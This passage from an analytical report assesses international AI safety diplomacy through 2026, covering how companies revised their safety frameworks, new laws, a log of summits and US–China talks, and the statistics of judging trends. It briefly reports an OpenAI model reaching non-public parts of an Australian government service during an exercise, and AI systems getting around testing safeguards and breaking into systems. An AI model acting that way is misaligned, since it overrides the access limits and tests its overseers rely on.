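### Frameworks that change after publication

Most of the scores above apply to only one version of a document. Anthropic's 34% is for its May 2025 policy, and METR's *Published company policies* shows five later versions.

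Zhu traced commitments through 12 pairs of successive document versions from seven companies. Of the 306 existing commitments that changed materially, 75% were weakened, removed or moved to another document. This is the best evidence so far that companies have been loosening their commitments, but the 75% figure excludes 173 new commitments. With those included, the share falls to 48% of all material changes. A third of the new commitments come from a single revision by Meta, and a count can't show whether a new commitment makes up for one the company dropped.

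No other person checked Zhu's coding, and a language model did the first pass. When two other models recoded a sample, the figures for weakening were 77% and 78%, slightly below his 85%, so at least the direction of the result doesn't depend on one coder.

Two of the changes relate directly to what companies promised at Seoul. Google DeepMind had defined one threshold partly by a doubling in the pace of AI research compared with 2020–2024, which an outsider could in principle have checked, but replaced this with "substantially accelerating from historical rates". In February 2026 Anthropic removed its commitment to pause unilaterally, which is in tension with the Seoul promise not to develop or deploy a model whose risks a company can't contain.

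Anthropic explained its decision at length, as the Seoul text requires. A coder should give it credit for the explanation and still record the weaker promise. xAI revised its framework four times without publishing any account of the changes. Zhu found that companies that did publish accounts failed to properly identify 64% of their material changes, or 30% by a lenient standard. Changes that weakened a promise were harder to spot than those that strengthened one.

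Companies can reasonably reply that their first thresholds were guesses and that never revising a policy would be worse. Some of the weakening probably does reflect what they have learned. But outsiders can't tell which changes do unless the company lists what it changed and why, which is a good reason to score the explanations as strictly as the frameworks.

### When the law requires the same document

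None of the requirements below applied to companies when the Seoul deadline passed. By December 2026, a company could have several reasons unrelated to a summit for publishing a framework.

| Rule | Status | What it covers | Binding? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its Code of Practice | Code issued July 2025 | A framework before a model goes on the market; updates to the EU's AI Office within five business days | The Act is; the Code is one way to comply |
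| California's SB 53 | In force since 1 January 2026 | Publishing and following a framework; a public justification within 30 days of a material change | Yes, with fines of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York's RAISE Act | Signed December 2025 | Publishing and implementing a framework | Yes, once in force |
| US federal review of frontier models | Agreed in August 2026 | Government review of new models | No |
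| White House Accord | Signed 29 September 2026 | Internal controls, audits and board oversight | No |

The federal review is hard to assess. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the review was voluntary. A month later, the advocacy group ARI (2026) was still asking President Trump, in a coalition letter, to publish the text.

The best evidence of whether the Seoul promise worked comes from the months before the Paris summit, but some companies needed no persuading. Anthropic published its first policy in September 2023, before the Bletchley summit. By September 2024, according to Alaga and colleagues, OpenAI and Google DeepMind also had frameworks, and 13 other companies had said they would publish theirs by February. Seven of those 13 (54%) appear in METR's index. Among the original signatories, an analyst can credit the promise with at most about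 those seven frameworks, and some of the seven companies may have been preparing for the EU's AI Act. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which didn't sign, haven't published frameworks. This hints that signing made a difference, but two companies are too few to show much.

A new framework from a large developer in 2026 is much weaker evidence, because California may have required it. The law could also encourage companies to promise less, since they can now be fined for breaking their own frameworks. There is no sign of this yet. In revisions that came with a published account, the share of commitments Zhu found weakened was 78% before the Californian law took effect and 72% afterwards, though this is based on only eight revisions.

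Zhang and colleagues see rules in several places converging on frameworks of this kind, and a legal duty is worth more than another voluntary document. A defender of the summits could therefore count a voluntary promise becoming law as a success, but lawmakers could have copied Anthropic's policy without any summit. To credit the Seoul commitments, an analyst would need evidence that a law's drafters relied on them, such as a reference in the text or in legislative hearings.

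The White House Accord raises the same problem for audits. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Five of them signed the Seoul commitments at the summit, and Nvidia joined later. All six had published frameworks by the end of 2025, so the Accord can't explain those frameworks. But if the companies now hire auditors, the summits shouldn't get the credit.

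As a test of voluntary promises, though, the Accord may turn out to be as clear as Seoul. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) reports that officials and company leaders agreed dates for four of its goals on 3 December. The companies are to hire external auditors by the end of the month, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, adds January dates for control standards and board reviews. Anyone can check in the new year which companies have named an auditor. Whether the auditors will publish anything is a separate question, and probably the more important one. (Searches should include SpaceX, the name under which some December reports list xAI.)

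### The New Delhi company commitments

The promises companies made around the New Delhi summit should be recorded separately, because neither sharing usage data nor testing models in more languages meets this report's rule for AI safety. Even perfect follow-through would provide no evidence about severe risks. Language testing could count if it covered those risks. Safeguards that work in English may fail in Hindi, so a published test of whether a model helps with biological weapons when asked in Hindi would count.

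Comparing compliance rates across the two summits would be misleading. If every company publishes some usage data before Geneva, compliance will appear to rise from 60% for Seoul to 100% for New Delhi, mainly because the New Delhi commitment requires less. For each company, the analyst should record what it published, when, and whether it was already publishing the same thing before February 2026.

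## Recording the talks and technical work held between summits

Officials and scientists hold many smaller meetings on AI between summits. To measure momentum, it is more useful to record what came of each meeting than to count them, because the count mostly reflects how many forums exist. Tanner and colleagues list seven international gatherings in about six weeks of June and July 2026, among them a G7 summit, a UN dialogue, an American summit on supply chains and a Chinese AI conference. The number of meetings can grow like this without any government becoming more worried about severe risks.

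### What to write down

An event log needs one row per meeting and six entries in each row:

- the planned date, and when someone announced it
- whether the meeting took place, and on what date
- the rank of the most senior person from each government
- any published output
- the date set for the next meeting
- who confirmed all this: both sides, one side or only the press

Analysts need to log the planned date of each meeting before it takes place, because a log compiled afterwards from news reports contains only meetings that happened and can't show cancellations. They should also write "unknown" when they can't find out whether a meeting took place, and "no" only when somebody has confirmed that it didn't.

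A made-up example shows why the count alone misleads.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Meetings due | 6 | 10 |
| Meetings held | 6 | 8 |
| Average delay | 5 days | 40 days |
| Meetings that published something substantial | 5 | 3 |
| Meetings that set a date for the next one | 5 | 2 |

The number of meetings held rose by a third, but most readers would still say that momentum was lost. The share of planned meetings that led to a substantial document fell from 83% to 30%, and most Year 2 talks ended without a date for the next round.

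Delays and missing documents are better indicators of momentum than the number of meetings, because it is easier to meet than to agree on a text. Officials who have nothing to announce often postpone. At Bletchley, the British government said France would host the next in-person summit in a year. The Paris summit opened 100 days later than that and produced the first declaration in the series with no clear safety commitment. A single delay like this is weak evidence, especially since France had also held the Olympics and a snap election in the meantime. Repeated delays to the same talks are much stronger evidence.

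Some meetings are useful even if nothing is published afterward. In *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, Chow (2026) reports that former American officials said talks with China give Washington valuable insight into Chinese advances and vulnerabilities. Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026) argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that the two governments need a habit of talking before something goes wrong. If they are right, regular meetings have some value even without output, but an analyst can see a habit only when meetings happen on schedule and close together, so the log still measures it better than a total does.

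### The log from February to early December 2026

| Event | Due | Held? | Rank | Published output | Next date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trump–Xi meeting, Beijing | May | Yes | Leaders | Plan for new AI safety talks | Unknown |
| G7 session with AI executives, Évian | 15–17 June | Yes | Leaders and executives | Declaration on child safety | Unknown |
| UN scientific panel's first report | July | Yes | 40 experts | The report | Before May 2027 |
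| UN Global Dialogue, Geneva | 6–7 July | Yes | Mixed, US at working level | Co-chairs' summary | May 2027, New York |
| Meeting of the Network, Seoul | July | Yes | Testing bodies | First best-practice document | Unknown |
| US–China AI talks, New York | September | Yes | Vice premier, Treasury secretary | Brief Chinese statement | November |
| Trump–Xi meeting, Washington | 23–25 September | Yes | Leaders | Two separate texts | November, Shenzhen |
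| UN General Assembly, New York | September | Yes | Leaders and ministers | Speeches | September 2027 |
| Second US–China AI exchange | November | Unknown | Unknown | None known | Unknown |
| Trump–Xi meeting, Shenzhen | 19 November | Yes | Leaders | Separate accounts | Mid-December, Miami |
| Geneva summit | 21–22 June 2027 | Not yet due | – | Dates, motto and priorities | – |

Nine of the ten events due by 5 December certainly took place, but most of them produced speeches, summaries or plans for more talks. The tenth was the one that was supposed to work out the practical details of a safety measure.

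The G7 session had the highest-ranking participants but produced little on safety. France took what Tanner and colleagues call the unprecedented step of inviting executives from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other companies, who discussed regulation, networks and AI infrastructure with the leaders over a working lunch. The leaders adopted nine declarations, including one on protecting children online, a topic the coding rule for AI safety excludes. An updated version of the G7's reporting scheme for AI developers had come out in May, but the leaders didn't mention it in their texts. The most relevant item may have been a discussion about sharing information on AI incidents, which would count as a joint action once governments agreed on how to do it.

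Safety was one of four themes at the UN Global Dialogue in July. The log should use the official figure of 163 delegations from the co-chairs' summary, although Tanner and colleagues describe all 193 member states sitting at the same table. The summary took so long to appear that one headline called it "finally published".

For this meeting, the rank of the delegates and the written submissions are more informative than attendance. The United States sent a senior adviser from the White House science office, who stressed adoption and economic growth. The organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions in the six months before the meeting. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help for countries with little AI expertise) first, while most other groups put safety first. This is fairly direct evidence that governments as a whole were less focused on safety than companies,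 researchers and campaigners were.

The General Assembly's mandate already provided for the next session, in May 2027, so its date is weak evidence of momentum. The mandate covers no later sessions, so a decision to hold a third would show new commitment.

The UN's scientific panel delivered its first report in time for the Dialogue. The report found that the length of the software tasks that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months, while reliable methods of controlling the agents lag behind. The panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, made no policy recommendations because they thought recommendations would politicise the evidence. The panel has a three-year mandate, so it could outlast the Dialogue it was meant to inform.

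In late July, Tanner and colleagues held a discussion among experts, who doubted that the UN General Assembly would achieve much in September unless the United States and China cooperated on something specific, such as incidents involving models that anyone can download. The forecast was useful because it named a condition and a date. That September, the Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of advanced AI. In the same week, the United States and China agreed on an incident channel, but they did so in Washington, outside the UN. The forecast was therefore right about which countries mattered, and the Assembly deserves little credit for the agreement.

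From outside, preparations for Geneva appear to be on schedule. The Swiss government has published the dates, the motto and two priorities and appointed someone to lead the work, but none of this commits other governments to anything. The next informative entry will be a draft declaration, which may come very late, since EU officials circulated the New Delhi draft only six days before that summit opened. The second UN Dialogue will take place in New York about a month before Geneva, and many of the same officials will presumably have to prepare for both.

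### Tests and reports as a measure of steady work

Technical work is harder to stage for publicity than a summit. The Network and the International AI Safety Report both came out of the first two summits, and their output is easy to track over time.

| Year | The Network | International AI Safety Report |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Launch and first joint test (November) | Interim edition (May) |
| 2025 | Joint tests (February and July), new name (December) | First full edition (January), shorter updates (October and November) |
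| 2026 | Seoul meeting and first best-practice document (July) | Second full edition (February) |

The Network started in San Francisco with ten members: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China was not a member. Germany and Italy had signed the Seoul statement of intent that led to the Network but did not join as separate members, and Kenya joined without having signed. Membership is easy to count but changes slowly, so it reveals little about any one interval between summits. An analyst should record which members took part in each test, because a member can stay on the list after it stops contributing staff.

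The content of the joint tests matters more than their number. In the first exercise, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same tests on one of Meta's models and compared results. Those tests covered general knowledge, invented answers and performance in several languages, but not severe harms. The second exercise tested whether safeguards hold up in ten languages. The third tested AI agents for leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyberattacks, which is closer to AI safety as defined here. Under strict coding, the series shows governments learning to test models together, and only the third exercise begins to test for dangers that the early summits discussed.

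It made sense for the first two tests to use harmless questions, because institutes that get different results from the same model on an easy question would certainly disagree on a hard one, such as whether the model helps with biological weapons. But counting "three joint tests on AI safety" overstates what governments did.

The best-practice document from July 2026 could change how each institute works from then on, whereas a joint test shows only that institutes can work together once. If a national institute cited the document in one of its own test reports, that would be evidence of such a change. Without such citations, the document is comparable to a summit declaration, though the people who wrote it were better informed. A further joint test with named participants and published results would be stronger evidence of momentum than another meeting.

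The scientific report has the steadiest record in the summit series. It has appeared at least once every calendar year since 2024, even as the host changed three times and the safety content of summit declarations clearly declined. On a yearly schedule, a third full edition would be due in early 2027. A long delay would be one of the clearest signs of lost momentum before the Geneva summit, because little else about the report has depended on politics.

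Small counts are sensitive to exact publication dates, even in this series. The report's second update came out on 25 November 2025, the last day of the main comparison period for a December 2026 reading. If it had come out a day later, the count for that period would have been one instead of two.

Analysts should also avoid counting the report and the UN panel as independent signs of interest. Bengio chairs the first and co-chairs the second, the two groups of scientists overlap, and both draw on much the same research. Together they are stronger evidence than either alone, but weaker than two unrelated efforts would be.

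### The US–China talks, step by step

Talks between the United States and China are probably the most important entries in the log and the hardest to fill in. Under President Biden, the two governments held one round of official talks on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, and never arranged another. A second meeting is therefore a better test of the new dialogue than the first was.

Chow reported that Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. The first conversation took place in New York four months later. According to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), China's commerce ministry called it the first AI dialogue under the two countries' economic and trade consultations. Wallstreetcn's *中美双方就人工智能进行了首次对话* adds that Vice Premier He Lifeng and US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent led the dialogue.

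Days later Xi visited Washington, and each government published its own summary of what they had agreed. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both. They match on the two main points, a dialogue on risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about incidents. The White House wrote that the next exchange "will occur by November 2026", while the Chinese State Council wrote that it "will occur in November 2026".

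The difference is small but affects what counts as a delay. A meeting in October would have satisfied the American wording but not the Chinese. An analyst should record both versions and measure any delay from 30 November, the latest date that either allows.

The word "next" also implies that New York was the first exchange. But on 8 October a Bloomberg reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the new dialogue would hold its first meeting and whether senior officials would attend. The spokeswoman suggested asking the responsible Chinese department, according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* So in early October, careful analysts could have disagreed about whether to record one meeting of the dialogue or none.

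Early sources can mislead too. Kelly and colleagues wrote that the Washington summit had ended without a formal AI agreement, in an article last updated on the Friday afternoon. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the White House released its summary late that night. The description by Kelly and colleagues is still accurate in one respect, since two separately worded summaries aren't a signed agreement. But an analyst relying only on their article would have missed the dialogue.

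#### What November was supposed to settle

The best description of the Chinese plans is a commentary by Yuyuan Tantian, an account linked to the state broadcaster, in Wallstreetcn's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*. Someone involved in the negotiations on the Chinese side said that time had been short in September, so China and the United States would take up specific issues in November. The commentary lists three issues. The governments would discuss how to grade AI risks and what counts as a major one. They would settle which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens to a party that doesn't report. They would also place AI in a wider setting that gives more countries a voice.

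Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November. According to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command". He also wanted to prevent misunderstandings between the two systems. The two agendas overlap on incidents, but EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) points out that China's public summary didn't list pre-release testing.

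There were few signs of an approaching meeting. He Lifeng and Bessent spoke by video on 6 November. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *何立峰与美国财政部长贝森特、贸易代表格里尔举行视频通话* (2026), covers only trade, including China's "serious concern" about recent American restrictions. On 17 November, EconoTimes reported that the governments still hadn't announced a date.

#### Whether the dialogue met

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Five days later, Gilad Abiri's Caixin commentary *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the US–China AI dialogue as scheduled for November and didn't mention a session. It is not established whether the two sides met in the six days left in the month, so the entry for 5 December should be "unknown".

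Analysts should count the Shenzhen meeting as the exchange only if both governments say it was. An American official could argue that it was, since Bessent had said beforehand that it would advance the dialogue. But if one government's claim were enough, almost any conversation between the leaders could count as meeting the deadline.

Silence is some evidence that nothing happened, and its strength depends on how likely the governments were to announce a session. Suppose *p* is the probability an analyst gave in advance to a November session, and *r* is the probability that the public would have heard of one by now. If a thorough search of both governments' announcements finds nothing, the probability that a session took place is:

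p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)]

With *p* at 70% and *r* at 90%, the result is 19%. If *r* is only 50%, the result is 54%, and the analyst has learned very little from the silence. A session led by a vice premier would almost certainly have become public, as the New York one did, but a video call between technical officials might not have.

#### What the leaders agreed on military AI

The only detailed account of an agreement on military AI comes from Bessent, who described the agreement on television the day after the Shenzhen meeting. His words support two different readings. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), he first speaks of humans being involved in "any military decisions" and then says that "no major military operation should be launched" without a human. The first statement would cover a drone choosing its target,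 while the second might let the drone choose by itself if a person had ordered the operation.

The Chinese account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), reports that Xi said the two countries should guard against AI's security risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". This is compatible with what Bessent said but much more general, and Xi was calling for it, whereas Bessent described something both men had accepted. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that more than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work.

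In November 2024, Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons, and both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting. The 2026 understanding covers more ground, but the evidence for it is weaker because so far only one participant has reported it. Its log entry should read "reported by one side, no agreed text". It is also a borderline case under the rule for AI safety, because many military AI systems are not advanced general-purpose models.

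#### Whether anyone staffs the channel

There is no public evidence that the incident channel works yet. EconoTimes found no public information on who would staff it, which incidents qualify or what either side should do after an alert. It also reported that an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian government statistics service in June 2026, during an internal exercise. Without a definition of a qualifying incident, nobody can say whether Washington would have to tell Beijing about a case like this, or whether the channel has failed to carry a message that it should have.

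Berkowitz notes that people compare the channel to the Cold War hotline between Washington and Moscow, which gives a rough benchmark. The two governments signed the hotline agreement on 20 June 1963, and the line opened 71 days later, on 30 August. By 5 December 2026, 71 days had also passed since Xi's visit to Washington ended. The benchmark is a little harsh, because the 1963 agreement already specified the cables and equipment, while the AI channel began as a sentence in two press documents. Still, the hotline shows that rivals can set up a link quickly once they have settled the details. The signs to look for are a named office on each side, a written definition of an incident and a test message.

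Fortune's *China and the U.S. agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the two countries also promised in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries. The signing belongs in the log as a planned event with no date.

The US–China record is strong evidence of attention to AI risk, which leaders of both countries took up at three meetings in seven months, but weak evidence of follow-through. An analyst counting joint actions could include the New York talks, the September agreement and the Shenzhen understanding, or only the first two if both sides must confirm an action. When the total is around a dozen, that choice alone could come close to changing the verdict on momentum. The next chance to check is in mid-December, when Trump and Xi are due to meet at the G20 summit in Miami.

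### When a subject changes venue

Forum shifting means moving a subject from one international venue to another, usually because the new one suits a government better. In the classic case, the United States was unhappy with progress on intellectual property in the responsible UN agency in the 1980s, so it took the subject into trade negotiations, where it could offer market access in return. Anyone measuring activity only at the UN agency would have concluded that interest was fading just before governments agreed on much stronger rules.

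An analyst who claims that a subject has shifted to a new venue should show that work on the same task began there, with at least some of the same governments, around the time it declined in the old venue. Following tasks instead of organisations helps to identify these shifts.

| Task | Venue in 2023–2024 | Venue in 2026 | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assessing the science | Report backed at Bletchley | The same report and the UN panel | More venues |
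| Testing models together | Leaders' statement at Seoul | The Network | Left the summits, still active |
| Defining severe risk | Ministers' plan at Seoul | Possibly the US–China dialogue | From 28 parties to two |
| Reporting incidents | None in the summit texts | G7 discussion, US–China channel | New task |

The third row is the most interesting. The summits dropped the Seoul ministers' plan to define severe risk, but two and a half years later Yuyuan Tantian expected the American and Chinese negotiators to discuss much the same question, including what counts as a major risk and which model behaviour counts as a serious loss of control. If the talks take it up, an analyst should report that the subject has continued but participation has collapsed. Of the 28 parties to the Seoul plan, which China never signed, only the United States would still have a say in the answer. The two negotiating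 governments are also the ones that most need outside scrutiny.

The rank of the delegates suggests the American shift is deliberate. In 2026 the United States sent an adviser to the UN Dialogue and its treasury secretary to the talks with China. At the Shenzhen gathering of Asia-Pacific leaders, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). That fits a government that will discuss AI risks with its main rival but doesn't want 190 other countries involved.

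A quarrel over tariffs or chips could delay safety talks in the new venue, because the AI dialogue grew out of the trade consultations and the same two officials have to handle both. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big disputes that remain. If the November exchange were delayed, trade would be a more likely cause than a loss of interest in AI risk, and an analyst would need to check whether other items on the trade agenda were delayed at the same time.

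New forums aren't always evidence of forum shifting. In July 2026, 29 countries signed an agreement to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025. No Western country joined, and some of the experts at Tanner and colleagues' discussion thought it was more about optics than clear commitments. In June, the United States and 34 other countries signed a statement on AI opportunity at a summit of Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on supply chains. Both show that governments are putting effort into AI diplomacy, but neither took over a safety task from the summits. An analyst who counted them as forum shifting would be recording a change of subject as if safety work had moved.

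### Talks that nobody announces

Some talks never appear in a public log. Intelligence agencies exchange information about threats, and former officials and scientists from rival countries hold unofficial discussions, known as track-two dialogues. Yuyuan Tantian interviewed core participants in such talks between the United States and China, and people from organisations that go back and forth between the two countries. These contacts may matter a great deal because they let people try out ideas their governments couldn't propose openly.

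Secret talks distort a trend only if the share that stays secret changes. Suppose governments hold ten meetings on AI safety every year. If six are public in the first year and four in the second, the number in the log falls by a third although activity hasn't changed. Governments could easily keep more meetings secret as AI becomes more closely tied to national security. If voters begin to worry about AI, governments might instead publicise meetings they used to hold quietly, and the number would rise with no increase in activity.

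Nobody can correct for this precisely, but some habits help. Unofficial meetings should go in a separate table, since they don't bind governments and their organisers have reasons to call them productive. Claims from unnamed sources should stay out of the main count until an official confirms them. When a past meeting becomes public, the analyst should add it under the date it took place, note when it became public, and keep the earlier version of the log. After a few years, comparing the two versions gives a rough idea of how much a new log tends to miss.

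## Judging a trend from few, noisy and steerable figures

Even an analyst with a complete log has few figures to work with. There have been only four summits, and the joint actions between two of them may number a dozen. Most verdicts on momentum are stronger than these figures can support. People pick an indicator after seeing the results, credit diplomacy for what was a reaction to outside events, or trust numbers that a host can easily raise.

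### What four summits can show

Suppose an indicator tracks nothing of interest, so its values for the four summits come in random order. Four different values can be ordered in 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 ways, of which one rises at every step and one falls at every step. The chance of an unbroken rise is therefore 1 in 24, and the chance of an unbroken trend in either direction is 1 in 12.

Most analysts look at several indicators, which gives luck several chances. Any one indicator has an 11 in 12 chance of showing no clean trend, so for six independent indicators the chance that at least one shows such a trend is:

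1 − (11/12)⁶ ≈ 41%

An analyst who finds one indicator with an apparent trend will think the odds against a fluke were 11 to 1, when the chance of finding at least one such trend among all the indicators they checked was about two in five. Naming the main indicator before collecting any data avoids this mistake. An analyst who didn't do that should at least report how many indicators they looked at.

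The 41% assumes that the six indicators are independent and that each one's values come in random order, and neither assumption quite holds. A longer guest list tends to raise attendance, signatures and news coverage together, so indicators from the same summit aren't independent. If all six always rose and fell together, they would amount to one indicator, and the chance would be 8%. The order isn't random either, because each host starts from what the previous one left. If every value is equally likely to be above or below the one before, an indicator has a 1 in 4 chance of moving in the same direction three times in a row, and the chance of at least one clean trend among six independent indicators is 82%.

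The main indicators for the real summits don't pass even this weak test. The number of countries signing by the close went 28, 27, 58, 86, so it dipped at Seoul before rising. The number of clear safety commitments went 3, 2, 0, 0, which isn't a clean fall because the last two values tie. Geneva will help more than one extra summit might seem to, because five values can come in 120 orders. The chance of a clean trend in either direction is then 1 in 60, and the 41% chance drops to about 10%.

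Counts within an interval are noisy too. Under the rule for joint actions set out earlier, a fall from 12 to nine meets the first test for lost momentum. But if nothing had changed, each of the 21 actions would have been equally likely to occur in either period, and the later period would have nine or fewer about a third of the time. The count would have to fall from 12 to four for the chance of a count that low to be under 5%. The rule's other conditions make a false alarm less likely, but a result that only just meets them should be described as probable at most.

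### Why the weights decide a composite index

A composite index combines several indicators into a single number by weighting and adding them, so the analyst seems not to have to choose among them. The standard guide is the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), written with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook says that a single figure is easier to interpret than a long list of indicators and helps the public hold governments to account. It also warns that an index can hide serious failings in one area, and that the choice of indicators and weights can become a political dispute.

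An invented case with three indicators, each scored out of 100, shows how easily this happens.

| | Interval 1 | Interval 2 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signatory countries | 40 | 90 | +50 |
| Safety commitments | 70 | 40 | −30 |
| Joint tests of AI models | 60 | 50 | −10 |
| **Index with equal weights** | **56.7** | **60.0** | **+3.3** |
| **Index with weights of 20%, 40% and 40%** | **60.0** | **54.0** | **−6.0** |

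From the same data, an analyst who weights the three components equally reports a rise, while one who gives signatures half the weight of each of the others reports a fall. If *w* is the weight on signatures and the other two components share the rest equally, the index changes by 70*w* − 20 points, so it rises whenever *w* is above about 29%. Equal weighting puts *w* at 33%, just above that threshold.

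According to the OECD handbook, most composite indexes use equal weights, but this is still a choice, and weights are "essentially value judgements" whatever method produces them. The handbook also warns about double counting. If someone added attendance to the invented index, two of the four indicators would measure breadth of participation, so equal weights would give breadth half the total.

The scale matters as much as the weights. The table gives signatures one point per country, so 100 countries would score 100. If the analyst scores them against the 193 UN members instead, the signature score rises from 21 to 47, and the equally weighted index falls from 50.2 to 45.5.

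Multiplying the scores and taking the cube root, instead of adding them, makes it harder for a high score on one indicator to make up for a low score on another. In the invented case, this reduces the rise from 3.3 points to 1.3. But the method would not work for the real summits, because New Delhi's zero for safety commitments would make its whole index zero.

The handbook recommends testing the index by varying the weights, scales and indicators and publishing the range of results. In this case, 52% of all possible sets of weights produce a rise and 48% a fall, so the direction of the index reflects little besides the analyst's priorities. The handbook is mainly about ranking countries at one point in time, and it lists change over time among the subjects it does not yet treat properly.

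A plain table with one row per indicator suits the summits better than an index. In the invented case, it would show signatures up a lot, commitments down a lot and joint tests down slightly. It should give the size of each change as well as the direction, since otherwise a drop of 10 points looks the same as a drop of 30. Counting the rises and falls and announcing that momentum fell by two to one would create another index, with equal weights. Defenders of indexes, whom the handbook calls aggregators, reply that a single number gets press coverage and therefore policymakers' attention. That is a decent reason to build an index of 70 countries and 20 indicators, but a table of three or four rows can fit in a news story as it is.

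### When the cause lies outside diplomacy

Any rise counts as momentum here, whatever its cause. But the cause matters when judging whether the summits work or whether the rise will last. Model releases, accidents and elections can all prompt governments to act faster than a summit does.

The biggest push in 2026 probably came from Mythos, an Anthropic model that is very good at finding weaknesses in computer systems. Kirton wrote in June that all the G7 leaders were "shocked" by it. The American government then barred foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from using models of this class. Froman's *Myths, Fables, and Hard Truths About AI Governance* describes this as a use of export controls, while Kirton calls it an executive order and counts it as a second shock. Bhutia's *Why the Hands-Off Approach to AI Regulation Is Ending* says governments were giving up a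 hands-off approach to AI. By August, Stan's *China is quietly anxious about Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reported private fears in Beijing as well.

More shocks followed. In mid-September, heads of AI companies made new commitments as part of a proposed slowdown. The Atlantic Council's *What the proposed AI slowdown means for the US, China, and humanity* (2026) assessed the proposal. *AI* (Parekh, 2026), a newsletter post from the end of that month, reports that OpenAI had paused training for the second time since July.

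On 21 September, leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission published a joint appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). They asked for mandatory testing before release, shared reporting of serious incidents, and work towards an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. Ten of the 20 countries had signed the Bletchley Declaration, so the call counts as a joint action. But the leaders said they were acting because AI systems had recently got around testing safeguards and broken into real systems, and they didn't mention the summits.

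Seven weeks later, six countries and ten companies signed a second text, the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). This one does credit earlier diplomacy, listing the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from Seoul among the efforts that "laid the groundwork". It also gives the Network a possible role in making test results comparable across countries. Diplomats routinely thank their predecessors, so the credit to Seoul is weak evidence that the summits mattered. The Network's possible role is stronger evidence, because governments could hardly have given it one if nobody had set it up.

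Most plausibly, new models and incidents created the urgency, while earlier meetings supplied institutions and wording that leaders could reuse. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) had argued in March that rapid progress might be politically feasible only in a crisis. If so, a quiet period between summits is poor evidence that diplomacy has failed, since what it has produced may prove useful later.

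Several checks help to separate a shock from the work of diplomats:

- List the outside events and their dates before looking at the count.
- Separate activities that governments had scheduled before the shock. The UN created its Global Dialogue in August 2025, so Mythos can't explain the July 2026 meeting.
- Compare a subject that the same officials handle but the shock didn't affect, such as quantum technology. If joint actions on both subjects rise equally, a busier diplomatic calendar is the likelier cause.
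- Count again after six months, because attention that follows an alarming event often fades, as in Downs's issue-attention cycle.

An analyst may also see more AI diplomacy after a shock because governments are meeting for reasons other than safety. After Washington held back the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many countries in Pax Silica, an American supply-chain initiative, wanted reassurance that they would keep access to American models, according to experts at the discussion Tanner and colleagues summarise.

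Elections are easier to plan for because their dates are usually known. France called September's Security Council meeting and signed the Paris call. It will elect a new president in spring 2027, shortly before the Geneva summit, and President Macron can't stand again. If French activity drops in May, a change of staff is as likely an explanation as a loss of interest.

### Speeding up and still falling behind

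A week after the leaders' September call, the political scientist Bremmer (2026) argued in *The world isn't governing AI fast enough* that governance is moving too slowly. Diplomacy can be gaining momentum compared with its own past and still be too slow to keep up with AI.

What matters for the second comparison is how much the technology changes while governments negotiate. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time for the length of software tasks at about 3.6 months for public models, below the UN panel's four to seven. The growth during a negotiation is:

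growth = 2^(length of negotiation / doubling time)

Suppose governments once took 12 months to agree on a common test, while the size of the tasks AI could handle doubled every seven months. Tasks would have grown 3.3-fold by the time governments agreed. Now suppose agreement takes only eight months, but task size doubles every 3.6 months. Governments need a third less time, yet tasks grow 4.7-fold during the negotiations, so the test is more out of date when it is adopted.

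The lengthening gaps between summits make this worse. The length of tasks AI can complete would have roughly doubled between Bletchley and Seoul if it doubled every seven months, and would grow about 21-fold between New Delhi and Geneva if it doubled every 3.6 months.

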